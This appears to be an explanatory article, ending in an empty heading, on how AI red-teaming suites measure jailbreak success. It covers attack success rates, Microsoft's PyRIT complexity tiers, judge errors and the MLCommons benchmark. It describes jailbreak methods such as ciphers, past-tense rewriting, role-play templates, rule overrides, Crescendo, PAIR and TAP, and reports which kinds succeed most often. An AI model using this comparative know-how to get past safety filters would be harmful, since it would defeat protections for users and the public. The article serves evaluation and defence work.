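# Attack complexity tiers in AI red-teaming, and whether safety degrades as attacks grow more sophisticated

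## What red-team suites count, and what makes an attack complex

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. It began as an exercise in thinking like an opponent, with no fixed technical procedure, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026). When the system is a large language model, the red team mostly writes prompts, looking for ones that draw out text the developer does not want the model to produce, such as instructions for a weapon or working malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, uses the word "jailbreaking" for prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

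Red teams long produced lists of failures. Increasingly, they use test suites that send large sets of prompts and report the percentage that succeed. Some suites first sort the attacks by complexity, as Microsoft (2025) does with its easy, moderate and difficult groups. Comparing success rates across such groups may show whether safety degrades as attacks grow more sophisticated, but that depends on what the suite counts as a success and how it defines complexity.

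A guardrail is anything meant to stop a model from giving a harmful answer. Some papers, including *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), use the word only for filters and checks that run while the model is in use, which a company can update without retraining the model. The broader sense, which also includes refusals the model learns in training, is more useful for interpreting an attack success rate, because a tester who sees only the final answer often can't tell which safeguard stopped an attack. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, identifies guardrails at five points: a filter on the incoming prompt, safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that precedes the conversation), further training of the model itself, intervention while the model is generating text, and a filter on the finished reply.

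Different attacks test different guardrails. An encoded request may get past a filter that looks for dangerous words, because the encoding hides them. But the model behind the filter must still decode the request to answer it, and may then refuse.

### From seed prompt to success rate

A test starts from a seed prompt, which is a harmful request in plain words. One example in the documentation of Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, an automated testing tool, is a question about how to loot a bank. The target (the model or application under test) refuses the question when it is asked directly. The tool then applies a transformation, in this case reversing the characters, and sends the result to the target. A judge scores the reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks.

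In symbols, following Xu and colleagues, let P be the seed prompt, T the transformation and M the target. The target receives T(P) and returns the reply R = M(T(P)). The judge is a function J(R, P) with the value 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It takes the original P as its input and ignores T(P), because a transformed prompt may look nothing like the request behind it. For n seed prompts with one attempt at each,

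ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(M(T(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ).

The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an ASR. Of the 76, 39 used classifiers and 35 used language models as judges, often combined with another method. The choice of judge matters, because the paper's judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7% on identical replies from one model.

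If the tester sends the seed prompts without the transformation, the same calculation gives the baseline. Even for a model with decent guardrails, the baseline often isn't close to zero. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests, for which Junjie Chu and colleagues, who created the set, had reported baselines between 0.31 and 0.52. Some of the requests turned out to be harmless, including a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. The judge counts an answer to such a question as a success, although the model has done nothing wrong. A high baseline can therefore result from the choice of prompts as easily as from weaknesses in the target, and the same problem affects the results of any attack built on those prompts.

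The denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) also varies. Microsoft's definition divides by the number of attacks, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that research papers usually report the share of *goals* the attacker achieved, where a goal is one seed prompt and the attacker may have had many tries at it. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of 100 seed prompts and 50 of the 500 attempts succeed. The ASR per attempt is 10%. The ASR per goal could be as low as 10%, if all the successes fell on the same ten prompts, or as high as 50%, if each fell on a different one.

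A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that these attacks mostly failed on these prompts, but neither figure measures safety in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a drawback of red-teaming that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

### Seven meanings of "complex"

Attack complexity has no agreed unit. The most common way to grade an attack is by the type of transformation it applies to the request. Replacing letters with a cipher seems simple, while rewriting the request as elaborate fiction seems less so. A second way is to count layers, meaning the techniques combined in one prompt. Both methods describe the text that reaches the target model.

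Another way to grade attacks is by the structure of the interaction. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, distinguishes single-turn attacks, where the tester submits one prompt and evaluates the reply in isolation, from multi-turn attacks, where the attacker pursues an objective over a conversation. Steps in a chain are different from turns. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and act on what it finds, may read a web page, pass a summary to another component and then send an email. A chained attack that starts with an instruction planted on the web page has to keep working through each of those steps, though the instruction itself may be in ordinary language.

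The remaining meanings of complexity concern the attacker's resources, which are the number of attempts, the attacker's skill, and the money or computing power used. These matter most to anyone worried about real misuse, and they are the hardest to judge from the text of a prompt.

It would be convenient if the seven rose together. They don't, as a few familiar kinds of attack show.

| Attack | Layers | Turns or steps | Attempts | Skill and cost |
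|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, sent again and again | None | One turn | Many | Almost none |
| Request in a standard cipher | One | One turn | One | Almost none |
| Optimised string added to the request | One | One turn | One, after a long search | Access to the model's internals, computing time |
| Conversation that escalates slowly | Often none | Several turns | One conversation | Patience and judgement, little money |
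| Random combination of known techniques | Two or more | Usually one turn | Many candidates | Little skill once the toolkit exists |
| Plain instruction hidden where an agent will read it | Often none | Several steps | One or more | Some knowledge of the agent |

The attack in the top row leaves the prompt unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 seed prompts mentioned above to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta with a reputation for refusing. They drew 50 replies to each prompt at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's wording is) and counted a prompt as broken if any of the 50 was harmful. The success rate was 0.83, whereas Chu and colleagues had reported 0.31 for the same model with one reply per prompt. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but 0.83 is close to the 0.88 reached by the best of the 17 jailbreak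 methods in the earlier study, most of which stayed below 0.6. The attack uses the simplest possible prompts but is among the most demanding in number of attempts.

The optimised string in the third row comes from GCG, which uses a model's gradients to search for characters that make refusal less likely. In one experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, the search ran for 500 steps on each request, then the attacker sent one prompt and collected one reply. Ranking attacks by their number of turns or layers would put GCG next to the cipher.

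The number of layers in an attack also doesn't show how much skill or money went into it. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 known techniques and had a program combine them at random, without adapting to the target's replies. They were looking for "universal" jailbreaks, combinations that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of weapons and cyber misuse. Finding one cost about $58 on average for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts choosing from the same techniques found many times more universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini with half as many tries. A prompt that looks like a specialist's work may therefore have been assembled at random.

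The skill an attack requires also tends to move from people into software. The attacks that Lopez Munoz and colleagues built into PyRIT range from converting a prompt once to having half a dozen models compose and refine a conversation together. The second kind is technically complex, but the person running it only has to choose a target, state an objective and set some parameters.

Surveys of the field have mostly stopped rating attacks on a single scale. Xu and colleagues rate each attack separately on the access it needs, whether it needs feedback from the target, and whether the attacker must run or train a helper model. Zhou, Sun and Meng's *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* sorts 43 methods along four operational dimensions, including whether the attacker queries the target once, in sequence or in parallel. It lists one family of persuasion prompts twice, as a parallel sweep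 and as a step-by-step refinement, although both use the same rhetorical techniques. A tier label such as "difficult" doesn't separate these properties, so a reader needs to know which of the seven meanings the suite's designers intended.

### Two claims about harder attacks

The statement that safety degrades as attacks grow more sophisticated can mean either of two things, and people slide between them.

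On one reading, it is the claim that mean ASR rises from the easy tier to the moderate tier and again to the difficult tier. This is an empirical claim and could easily be false. A transformation may garble a request so badly that the target model can no longer interpret it. Developers may also have trained the model against a well-known difficult attack and overlooked a simple one. Timm and colleagues found that some of the techniques in their random combinations reduced success, so adding a layer can make an attack less effective.

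The other reading is that an attacker who is allowed more can break at least as much as one who is allowed less. This is true by definition, because the better-equipped attacker can still use the simple attacks.

A lower ASR for difficult attacks doesn't necessarily mean that the target copes well with sophistication, because those attacks may succeed where easy ones fail. Suppose a suite tries each of 100 requests once with an easy attack and once with a difficult one. The easy attacks break 20 requests and the difficult attacks break 15, with 10 requests in common. The ASR is 20% for the easy tier and 15% for the difficult tier, but an attacker who uses both breaks 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 requests, including five that withstood the easy attacks.

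The second claim is true whatever the data look like, so a suite can't confirm it, but it can measure the size of the increase. In the example, the difficult attacks succeeded on five of the 80 requests where the easy attacks had failed. That number depends on the overlap between the tiers, which can't be calculated from the two ASRs alone. With the same 20 easy and 15 difficult successes, the combined total could be anything from 20 (every difficult success repeats an easy one) to 35 (none does).

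The guarantee holds only if the attacker can make the extra attempt and recognises a harmful reply. If a service closes accounts after suspicious prompts, a failed difficult attack may prevent the attacker from trying the easy one. Even then, having more options can harm only an attacker who chooses badly among them, though that is perhaps the more realistic case.

Repeated attempts are the purest instance of the second claim, since nothing changes except the number of tries. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

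1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the target refuses a request 99 times in 100 (p = 0.01), an attacker who tries 392 times has a 0.98 chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because it was the number of replies per request in a published comparison, in which a method based on repeated sampling scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. The sampling method in effect got 392 tries at each request and GCG got one, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better.

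The formula applies to one request at a time, so using an average ASR for p can mislead badly. Two targets can both have an ASR of 10% on a single attempt but differ under repeated attempts. If every request has a 10% chance of success against the first target, ten attempts raise the expected share of broken requests to 65%. If one request in ten always succeeds against the second and the other nine never do, the share stays at 10% however many attempts are made. Chouldechova and colleagues found something close to this contrast in experiments on Llama 2 models. The success rate for single replies stayed near 0.2 over most of the temperature range, but the rate over 49 replies rose with temperature because many requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

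## Microsoft's red-teaming tools and their easy, moderate and difficult tiers

Microsoft released the AI Red Teaming Agent as a public preview in April 2025. It runs in Azure AI Foundry (since renamed Microsoft Foundry), the company's platform for building applications on language models, and automates the routine part of a red team's work. Thigpen (2025) argues in *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* that manual red-teaming takes so much time and expertise that it can become a bottleneck for many organisations.

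The Agent's attacks come from PyRIT, the open-source toolkit it is built on. PyRIT grew out of one-off scripts, and Microsoft's red team had used it in more than 100 operations by the time Lopez Munoz and colleagues described it in 2024. A PyRIT user chooses the transformations (converters) and the judge (a scorer). The toolkit stores the original and converted versions of each prompt, so a tester can trace a prompt in Morse code back to the original request. The Agent makes most of these choices for the user and adds harmful requests, a judge and a report.

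### From a scan to a scorecard

According to Microsoft's 2025 guide *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, a scan by default uses ten seed prompts for each of four categories: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If the user adds nothing else, the tool sends these 40 prompts unchanged and reports a baseline. The user can also add attack strategies, Microsoft's term for transformations and other methods of attack, and the tool applies each one to all 40 prompts.

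The guide's default groups have three strategies in the easy tier (Base64 encoding, reversed characters and Morse code), one in the moderate tier (rewriting the request in the past tense) and one in the difficult tier (rewriting the request in the past tense, then encoding it in Base64). A full scan therefore sends 240 prompts, of which 40 are baseline, 120 easy, 40 moderate and 40 difficult.

Language models then score each reply for the relevant kind of harm, and the tool compiles a scorecard. The scorecard gives the ASR for the baseline and each tier, overall and by risk category, so a reader can look up, for example, the moderate-tier ASR for self-harm. It also gives figures for individual strategies and has a row for every attempt, with the conversation, the strategy, its tier and the judge's reason. The sample scorecard in the guide doesn't show whether safety falls with complexity,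 because every rate in it is a placeholder of 0.00.

### Labels that rank effort

Microsoft defines attack complexity as "the effort an attacker needs to put in conducting the attack". An easy attack, such as translating a prompt into an encoding, takes little effort. A moderate attack requires resources such as a second generative model. A difficult attack requires significant resources and effort, such as both a generative model and knowledge of search algorithms.

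The labels therefore rank the attacker's effort. In Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.scenario.scenarios.foundry_scenario*, as of December 2025, a programmer typed a tag beside each strategy's name rather than calculating it from success rates. A "difficult" attack is hard to carry out, but a target may still resist it easily.

The labels are rough even as a ranking of effort. The default difficult attack uses a language model to change the prompt's tense and applies a standard encoding, which a computer can do almost instantly. It involves no search, so it seems to be moderate by Microsoft's own definition.

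By 2026 PyRIT's tiers were much larger than these default groups. Microsoft's *Foundry Scenarios*, part of the toolkit's documentation, lists 20 easy strategies, one moderate strategy and four difficult ones.

Seven of the easy strategies are ciphers or encodings, such as Base64, Morse code and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Eight alter or rearrange the characters, for instance by adding accents, inserting spaces or substituting lookalike letters. Three exploit how computers store and display text, for instance by using pictures made of characters.

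The remaining two fit less well. One adds a suffix to the request. Microsoft calls this an "adversarial suffix" in its overview of the Agent, which suggests an optimised string like those of GCG, but the PyRIT code from December 2025 adds three exclamation marks. Such a small change to the request should leave the ASR close to the baseline.

The other picks a stock jailbreak template at random and inserts the seed prompt. A template might tell the model that it is in a special testing mode, or give it a character to play. Templates count as easy because the attacker only has to copy wording that someone else worked out. Unlike a cipher, which changes the spelling of a request, a template changes the apparent situation in which the model receives it. The MLCommons benchmark in the next section measures encodings and role-play separately.

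The only moderate strategy uses a language model to rewrite the request in the past tense, so a question about how to do something becomes one about how people once did it.

In the difficult tier, Crescendo opens with harmless questions and escalates over successive turns. PyRIT's "multi-turn" strategy gives a second language model an objective, and that model writes each message based on the target's last reply. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attacker on Gandalf, a Lakera chatbot that guards a password at each of ten increasingly strict levels of defence. Their attacker, which ran on GPT-4o, extracted the passwords for the first four levels.

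PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses an attacker model to write a prompt, revise it based on the target's reply and try again. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) tries several versions at each step and drops the least promising. Any of the four difficult strategies may query the target many times for one seed prompt, while an easy strategy queries it once, so the difficult tier also gets more attempts.

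Users can also combine strategies. The converters run in sequence, each on the output of the one before. The 2025 guide to the Agent limited combinations to two strategies. PyRIT allows any number of converters but at most one attack from the difficult tier, so a user can pair Crescendo with a cipher but not with TAP. PyRIT doesn't give a combination its own complexity tag.

### What "difficult" has meant

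At the April 2025 launch, Thigpen described all three tiers as ways to achieve "single turn attack success", and according to that year's guide, the Agent supported only single-turn interactions. By December, the difficult tier in PyRIT consisted of two multi-turn attacks, and the 2026 documentation added PAIR and TAP.

| Tier | Default groups in the Agent, 2025 | PyRIT code, December 2025 | PyRIT documentation, 2026 |
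|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Base64, reversed characters, Morse code | 20 strategies | The same 20 strategies |
| Moderate | Past tense | Past tense | Past tense |
| Difficult | Past tense plus Base64 | Crescendo, multi-turn | Crescendo, multi-turn, PAIR, TAP |

A difficult-tier ASR from the original groups measures a model's resistance to a single prompt disguised twice. In PyRIT, the same label now covers persistent attackers that adapt to the target's replies. The two scores aren't comparable, so a higher ASR under the newer definition wouldn't be evidence that a model had become less safe.

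The Agent and the PyRIT scenario are separate products, as a comment in the December code makes clear, so the date of a scan doesn't settle which definition applies. The Agent did gain conversational attacks, and in November Microsoft (2025) published sample code for a scan with five turns. Microsoft's *AttackStrategy type*, which lists the options available to a programmer, includes Crescendo and multi-turn but neither PAIR nor TAP. Yet *github Azure/azure-sdk-for-python azure-ai-evaluation_1.16.2* (2026), Microsoft's release notes from March, still gives DIFFICULT as an example of a converter strategy. This suggests that the Agent's difficult tier remained a combination of rewritings, so two teams could report a "difficult" ASR in the same month and mean quite different attacks.

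### Twenty strategies against one

Unequal tier sizes cause trouble even when the definitions stay fixed. Suppose each of the 20 easy strategies succeeds on 5% of requests, and so does the one moderate strategy. Both tiers then have an average ASR of 5%. But if the successes are independent, the formula for repeated attempts applies, and an attacker who tries every easy strategy on a request succeeds at least once with probability

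1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64.

An attacker who has only the moderate tier still has a 0.05 probability of at least one success. Four independent difficult strategies at 5% each would give 0.19. The tiers look equally dangerous when compared by average success rate, but the easy tier looks far worse than the others when compared by the chance of at least one success. Neither result is evidence about sophistication, since every strategy in the example is equally effective.

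Assuming independence probably makes the combined figure too high. ROT13 is a Caesar cipher with a different shift, and a model that recognises a harmful request in one will probably recognise it in the other. If all 20 strategies broke exactly the same requests, the combined figure would be 5%.

Averages can also hide a strong attack. If the stock jailbreak templates work 60% of the time and the other 19 easy strategies never work, the easy tier has an average ASR of 3%. A moderate strategy that works 10% of the time then appears more than three times as effective as the easy tier, although the jailbreak templates are six times as effective as that strategy.

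The moderate tier's ASR measures only one kind of rewriting, which puts the request in the past tense. If a developer trains a model to recognise harmful requests in the past tense, the moderate ASR may fall to zero while the easy and difficult ASRs stay the same. A reader who saw only the tier labels might conclude that the model was unusually good at resisting attacks of medium sophistication.

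### What the scorer counts as a success

The example run in PyRIT's 2026 documentation tests GPT-4o with a plain request and a Base64 request. The attack success rate is 0% for each, based on a single result. The scorer uses another model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether the reply is a refusal and then inverts the answer, so anything other than a refusal counts as a success for the attacker. According to Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer*, a reply blocked by a content filter also counts as a refusal.

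A model that doesn't refuse may still give no help, for example because it misreads a garbled cipher and answers a different question. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that PyRIT's model-based scorers sometimes flagged off-topic replies as harmful and sometimes missed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite language. Microsoft's red team therefore collected several hundred replies, had people grade them, and compared the scorers' results with the human grades.

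On this test, the scorer in the example has an accuracy of 87.85%. Its precision is 0.87, so 87% of the replies it marks as successes are real successes. Its recall is 0.88, so it catches 88% of the real successes. Together, these figures imply that about 48% of the graded replies were real successes and that the scorer wrongly marked about 12% of the rest as successes. The missed successes and false successes nearly cancel out, so the scorer would report an ASR of 49% on the graded set.

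They don't cancel when real successes are rare. If only 5% of attacks succeed and the error rates stay the same, the reported ASR is

0.88 × 5% + 0.12 × 95% ≈ 16%.

The error rates probably won't stay the same, because a scan of a well-trained model produces many curt refusals that any judge can recognise. Errors that differed between tiers would distort a comparison more. There is some reason to expect this, because ciphers seem more likely than fluent past-tense questions to confuse a target, and confused replies would inflate the easy tier's success rate.

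Song explains that a multi-turn attack ends once its judge returns a verdict of success. A judge that checks only for refusals could therefore stop a slowly escalating conversation at its harmless opening and record a success. The 87.85% accuracy figure doesn't measure this risk, because Microsoft's test uses single replies.

Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives results for several other scorers, including a refusal scorer that runs on GPT-4o (precision 0.76, recall 0.96). Another checks directly whether the reply achieved the attacker's objective (precision 0.87, recall 0.55 in one configuration). By the same arithmetic, the refusal scorer would report an ASR of 61% on the graded set and the objective scorer would report 31%, compared with the 48% found by human graders.

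PyRIT's scorer has also changed. The default in December 2025 counted an attack as successful only if the reply was not a refusal and Azure's content filter rated it harmful. That should exclude harmless answers to misread questions, which count as successes when the scorer checks only for refusal.

### Tier results from a real scan

Fox (2025), in *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, gives a rare set of actual tier results. Fox, a developer at Microsoft, scanned a shopping assistant that answers questions from the product database of a fictional outdoor store. With GPT-4o mini behind Azure's content filter, the assistant had an ASR of 0%. With Llama 3.1 8B the ASR was 2%, and with Hermes 3 3B, a small model that she chose because of its description as "neutrally-aligned", it was 12.5%. For Hermes she broke the result down by tier:

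| Tier | Successes | Attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| Moderate | 2 | 16 | 12.5% |
| Difficult | 3 | 16 | 18.8% |

The attack success rate rises with each tier, as it would if safety degraded with complexity, but only seven attacks succeeded in total. Five of those successes came from the 40 attacks in the easy and difficult tiers. If the five had been distributed at random among those 40 attacks, three or more would have fallen in the difficult tier about 31% of the time.

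Fox had also combined past-tense rewriting and URL encoding in her difficult attack because those two strategies had worked best in previous scans. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it gives the difficult tier an advantage over a typical combination of a moderate and an easy strategy.

One of the three successes in the difficult tier is doubtful as well. When asked about making a gun from carbon fibre, the assistant recommended a GPS navigator and added that it was not suitable for making a gun. The judge counted this as a success, which Fox attributes to the model trying fairly hard to answer. Without this success, the difficult tier has an ASR of 12.5%, the same as the moderate tier.

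Software bugs can also create or hide differences between tiers. The March 2026 release notes describe a bug that affected the past-tense and DIFFICULT strategies. The tool called the user's own application instead of Microsoft's adversarial model, and the results showed the application's replies as the attacker's messages. If the application refused to help with the rewriting, the tool may have sent that refusal back to it as the attack. This would lower the moderate and difficult ASRs without affecting the easy tier.

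The same release fixed the ASR for hate and unfairness, which had always come out as 0%. Fox's scan of Hermes recorded no successes among 16 attacks in that category, though it's unclear whether her version of the software had the fault. In April 2026, *github Azure/azure-sdk-for-python azure-ai-evaluation_1.16.6* (2026) listed a fix for multi-turn attacks that had been "failing silently" with version 0.11 of PyRIT. A user who didn't inspect the individual conversations could have mistaken attacks that never ran for attacks the target resisted.

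Microsoft recommends reviewing the results before acting on them. It warns that generative models evaluate the responses, that these evaluations can vary, and that false positives are always possible. It also notes that the scans contain only adversarial prompts, so an ASR of 10% doesn't mean that one in ten real conversations goes wrong.

The tests for agents are also limited to synthetic data and mock tools, and Microsoft describes those for data leakage and prohibited actions as single-turn and English-only. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, an outside assessment, found gaps in how PyRIT tracks an agent's state and analyses its behaviour over long tasks. An attack on an agent may depend on that state and behaviour. None of the four strategies in the difficult tier is specific to agents.

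## The MLCommons benchmark of plain requests and single-prompt attacks

Fox's scan of a shopping assistant recorded only seven successful attacks, too few to show a trend. MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks with contributors from industry and universities, has run a much larger comparison of plain and disguised requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

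The benchmark has 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazard categories that range from violent crime to defamation. Each model receives the seeds in plain words and again disguised by known jailbreak techniques. Each attack is a single prompt that the attacker can't revise after seeing the reply. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks but report results for eleven, because a limitation in the judge made the twelfth unusable. They keep the exact attacks secret, partly so that developers can't train models to pass the test.

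In this benchmark, complexity means the type of transformation. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) introduced three tiers in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* to decide which mechanisms to cover. Tier 1 mechanisms go into the benchmark's reported results, and Tiers 2 and 3 widen the coverage for research. The tiers don't rank difficulty, so a Tier 3 attack may well be simpler than a Tier 1 attack.

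### The Resilience Gap

The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, the fall in a model's rate of safe replies when an attacker disguises the requests:

Resilience Gap = safe-reply rate at baseline − safe-reply rate under attack.

In an example from MLCommons, a model gives safe replies 80% of the time at baseline and 60% under attack, so its gap is 20 percentage points. A negative gap means a model gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain requests. Across all eight models, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points.

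The pairing matters because an ASR alone doesn't measure how much the attack contributed. Under attack, the sexual content and violent crimes categories had similar rates of unsafe replies, 17.67% and 16.67%, but their baseline rates were 20.31% and 1.56%. The disguises account for nearly all the unsafe replies about violent crimes, while plain requests for sexual content drew unsafe replies slightly more often than disguised ones. Both conditions used the same seeds, so the changes can't be explained by differences in the underlying requests.

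The gap is a net figure, however. It equals b − c, where b is the share of cases in which a disguise turns a safe reply into an unsafe one, and c is the share in which it does the reverse. Since 11.08% of baseline replies were unsafe, c can be anything from 0 to 11.08%, which puts b between 7.57% and 18.65%. An attacker who can send both versions of a request cares about b, which may be more than twice the gap. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduced the gap with version 0.5 of the benchmark in *AILuminate Security*, which lists changes in each direction as something a tester can count separately.

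### Smaller and larger models

The average combines two very different groups. The three smaller models (Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B) had a mean gap of about 21 points. Among the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. If each model counts equally in the overall figure, the mean gap for the larger five was

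(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points.

On average, then, the attacks made the larger models no less safe, at least as far as the judge could tell.

Three models are a weak basis for a claim about size, and Maple and colleagues call the finding preliminary. The cutoff between the size classes also affects the result. It is set at 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B counts as large. If that model had been in the smaller class, its negative gap would have lowered that class's mean to about 16 points or less.

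### Which disguises worked

The benchmark sorts attacks by how they manipulate the prompt. The differences between categories are large:

| Category | What the prompt does | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | Gives the model a character or a stock scenario | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | Asks for the answer inside a structured format | 32.8% |
| Encodings and Unicode tricks | Changes how the text is represented | 12.0–14.9% |
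| Direct overrides | Tells the model to disregard its rules | 12.0–14.9% |
| Perturbations (two categories) | Alters spelling or wording but keeps the meaning | 12.0–14.9% |
| Plain request | Asks directly | 11.08% |

The weaker categories did only one to four points better than asking plainly, while role-play did about 25 points better. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they give the model a reason to comply or a format to fill in than when they only change the surface of the request.

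The effort an attack takes predicts little about its success in these results. One of the two perturbation categories covers edits made by hand, and the other covers reusable changes that attackers find through automated rewriting or long searches. Both scored below 15%, far behind role-play templates that anyone can copy. Microsoft's easy tier includes both stock templates and encodings, so its average would mix one of the strongest categories here with one of the weakest.

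Grouping the attacks into the broader families of MLCommons' own taxonomy would also hide the pattern. One family contains encodings and wrappers, and another contains direct overrides and role-play, so each pairs a weak category with a strong one.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports a similar order for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Attacks that put the request in a formal format succeeded 65.2% of the time, compared with 26.0% for attacks that obscured it. But other rankings in the same tests depended on the target. On GPT-4, methods that revise a prompt using the target's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for methods that try independent variants. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with rates of 26.8% and 50.9%.

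With differences this large, the overall ASR depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Suppose three of eleven attacks succeed 34% of the time and the other eight succeed 13% of the time. The average is 18.7%, very close to the benchmark's figure. If eight attacks succeeded at the higher rate and three at the lower, the average would be 28.3%, although no model had become less safe. Goel and colleagues saw this effect in version 0.5, where a few tactics accounted for many of the successful attacks and the weak ones lowered the overall score.

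### The capability threshold

A low ASR for encodings may mean that the models couldn't decode the requests, rather than that they refused them. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold, an idea they attribute to earlier research. Below the threshold, a model can't interpret the disguised prompt and gives a harmless reply for reasons unrelated to safety. Above it, the attack succeeds unless the model's safety training covers that kind of disguise.

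As models improve, the ASR of an encoding might therefore rise and later fall. A low ASR could come from a model too weak to decode the prompt or from one that decodes it and refuses. A tester could distinguish the two by sending harmless questions in the same encoding and checking whether the model answers them.

The negative gaps are harder to explain. A model that responded only to the request and ignored the disguise would have a gap of zero, apart from chance. A clearly negative gap means that the disguise made the replies safer or made them look safer to the judge. Maple and colleagues say that a model may have failed to interpret the prompt, refused because it recognised a jailbreak, or given an unsafe reply that the judge couldn't decode. Their data don't distinguish among these explanations.

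Models as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 seem less likely than small ones to fail to interpret the prompt. If the capability threshold were the only factor, the smaller models would be protected by their inability to decode, which is the opposite of the split by size. Results for each model in each attack category would help, but MLCommons is withholding them until it can report margins of error.

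Refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak does protect a model, but it may also lead the model to refuse harmless requests written in the same style. MLCommons may test for this separately in future. For now, Maple and colleagues recommend reading resilience scores alongside capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

### Choosing the seeds and settings

The attacks narrowed the range of rates across hazards from almost 19 points at baseline to about eight.

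| Hazard | Baseline unsafe | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Maple and colleagues reason that the hazards with the lowest baseline rates have the most refusals for an attack to overcome. That is plausible, but the baseline also depends on how MLCommons picked the seeds.

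MLCommons began with about 12,000 public prompts, sent them to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. For each hazard, it then took the 75 remaining prompts with the most safe replies. Two reviewers chose 24 of these, preferring short, clear requests that would be easy to transform. This procedure favours requests that most models refuse and a few answer, which leaves plenty of room for an attack to increase the number of unsafe replies. A random sample of harmful requests might have produced a smaller gap between plain requests and attacks.

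Every selected seed had drawn replies judged unsafe from at least two of the 12 screening models (16.7%). Yet in the main test, where 24 plain violent-crime seeds were each sent once to eight models, only three of the 192 replies (1.56%) were judged unsafe. The eight models may be safer than the 12 used for screening. Some of the screening verdicts may also have been mistakes, because MLCommons used the benchmark's own judge. Selecting prompts with a couple of unsafe verdicts and many safe ones will pick up some only because the judge erred, and those errors needn't recur.

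Version 0.5 used different seeds and models. Its baseline unsafe rate for violent crimes was 24.8%, and the gap for that hazard was 19.3 points, slightly below the version's average. Sexual content had the smallest gap in both versions, so that result looks more reliable than the unusually large gap for violent crimes.

MLCommons also chose the attack settings by their results. It tried documented settings of each attack on about 15 other prompts and three development models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 7B), then kept those with the highest ASR. The benchmark therefore runs each attack with settings that are close to the best for those three models. Attacks with many settings had more chances to do well. Two of the three models are small, so the chosen settings may work better on small targets, which would exaggerate the difference between the size classes.

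Qwen 2.5 7B was a development model and a target, and it helped generate the prompts for one of the attacks. MLCommons noticed only after running the tests that it had used a target to write prompts, and it kept the results. Maple and colleagues calculate that leaving out the affected attack would lower Qwen's unsafe rate by at most (1 − R)/10, where R is its unsafe rate under attack. If R were 0.3, the reduction could be as much as seven points, which would reduce the smaller models' mean gap by more than two points. The calculation doesn't account for any bias from choosing the settings of the other attacks on the same model.

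### What the judge's errors do to the gap

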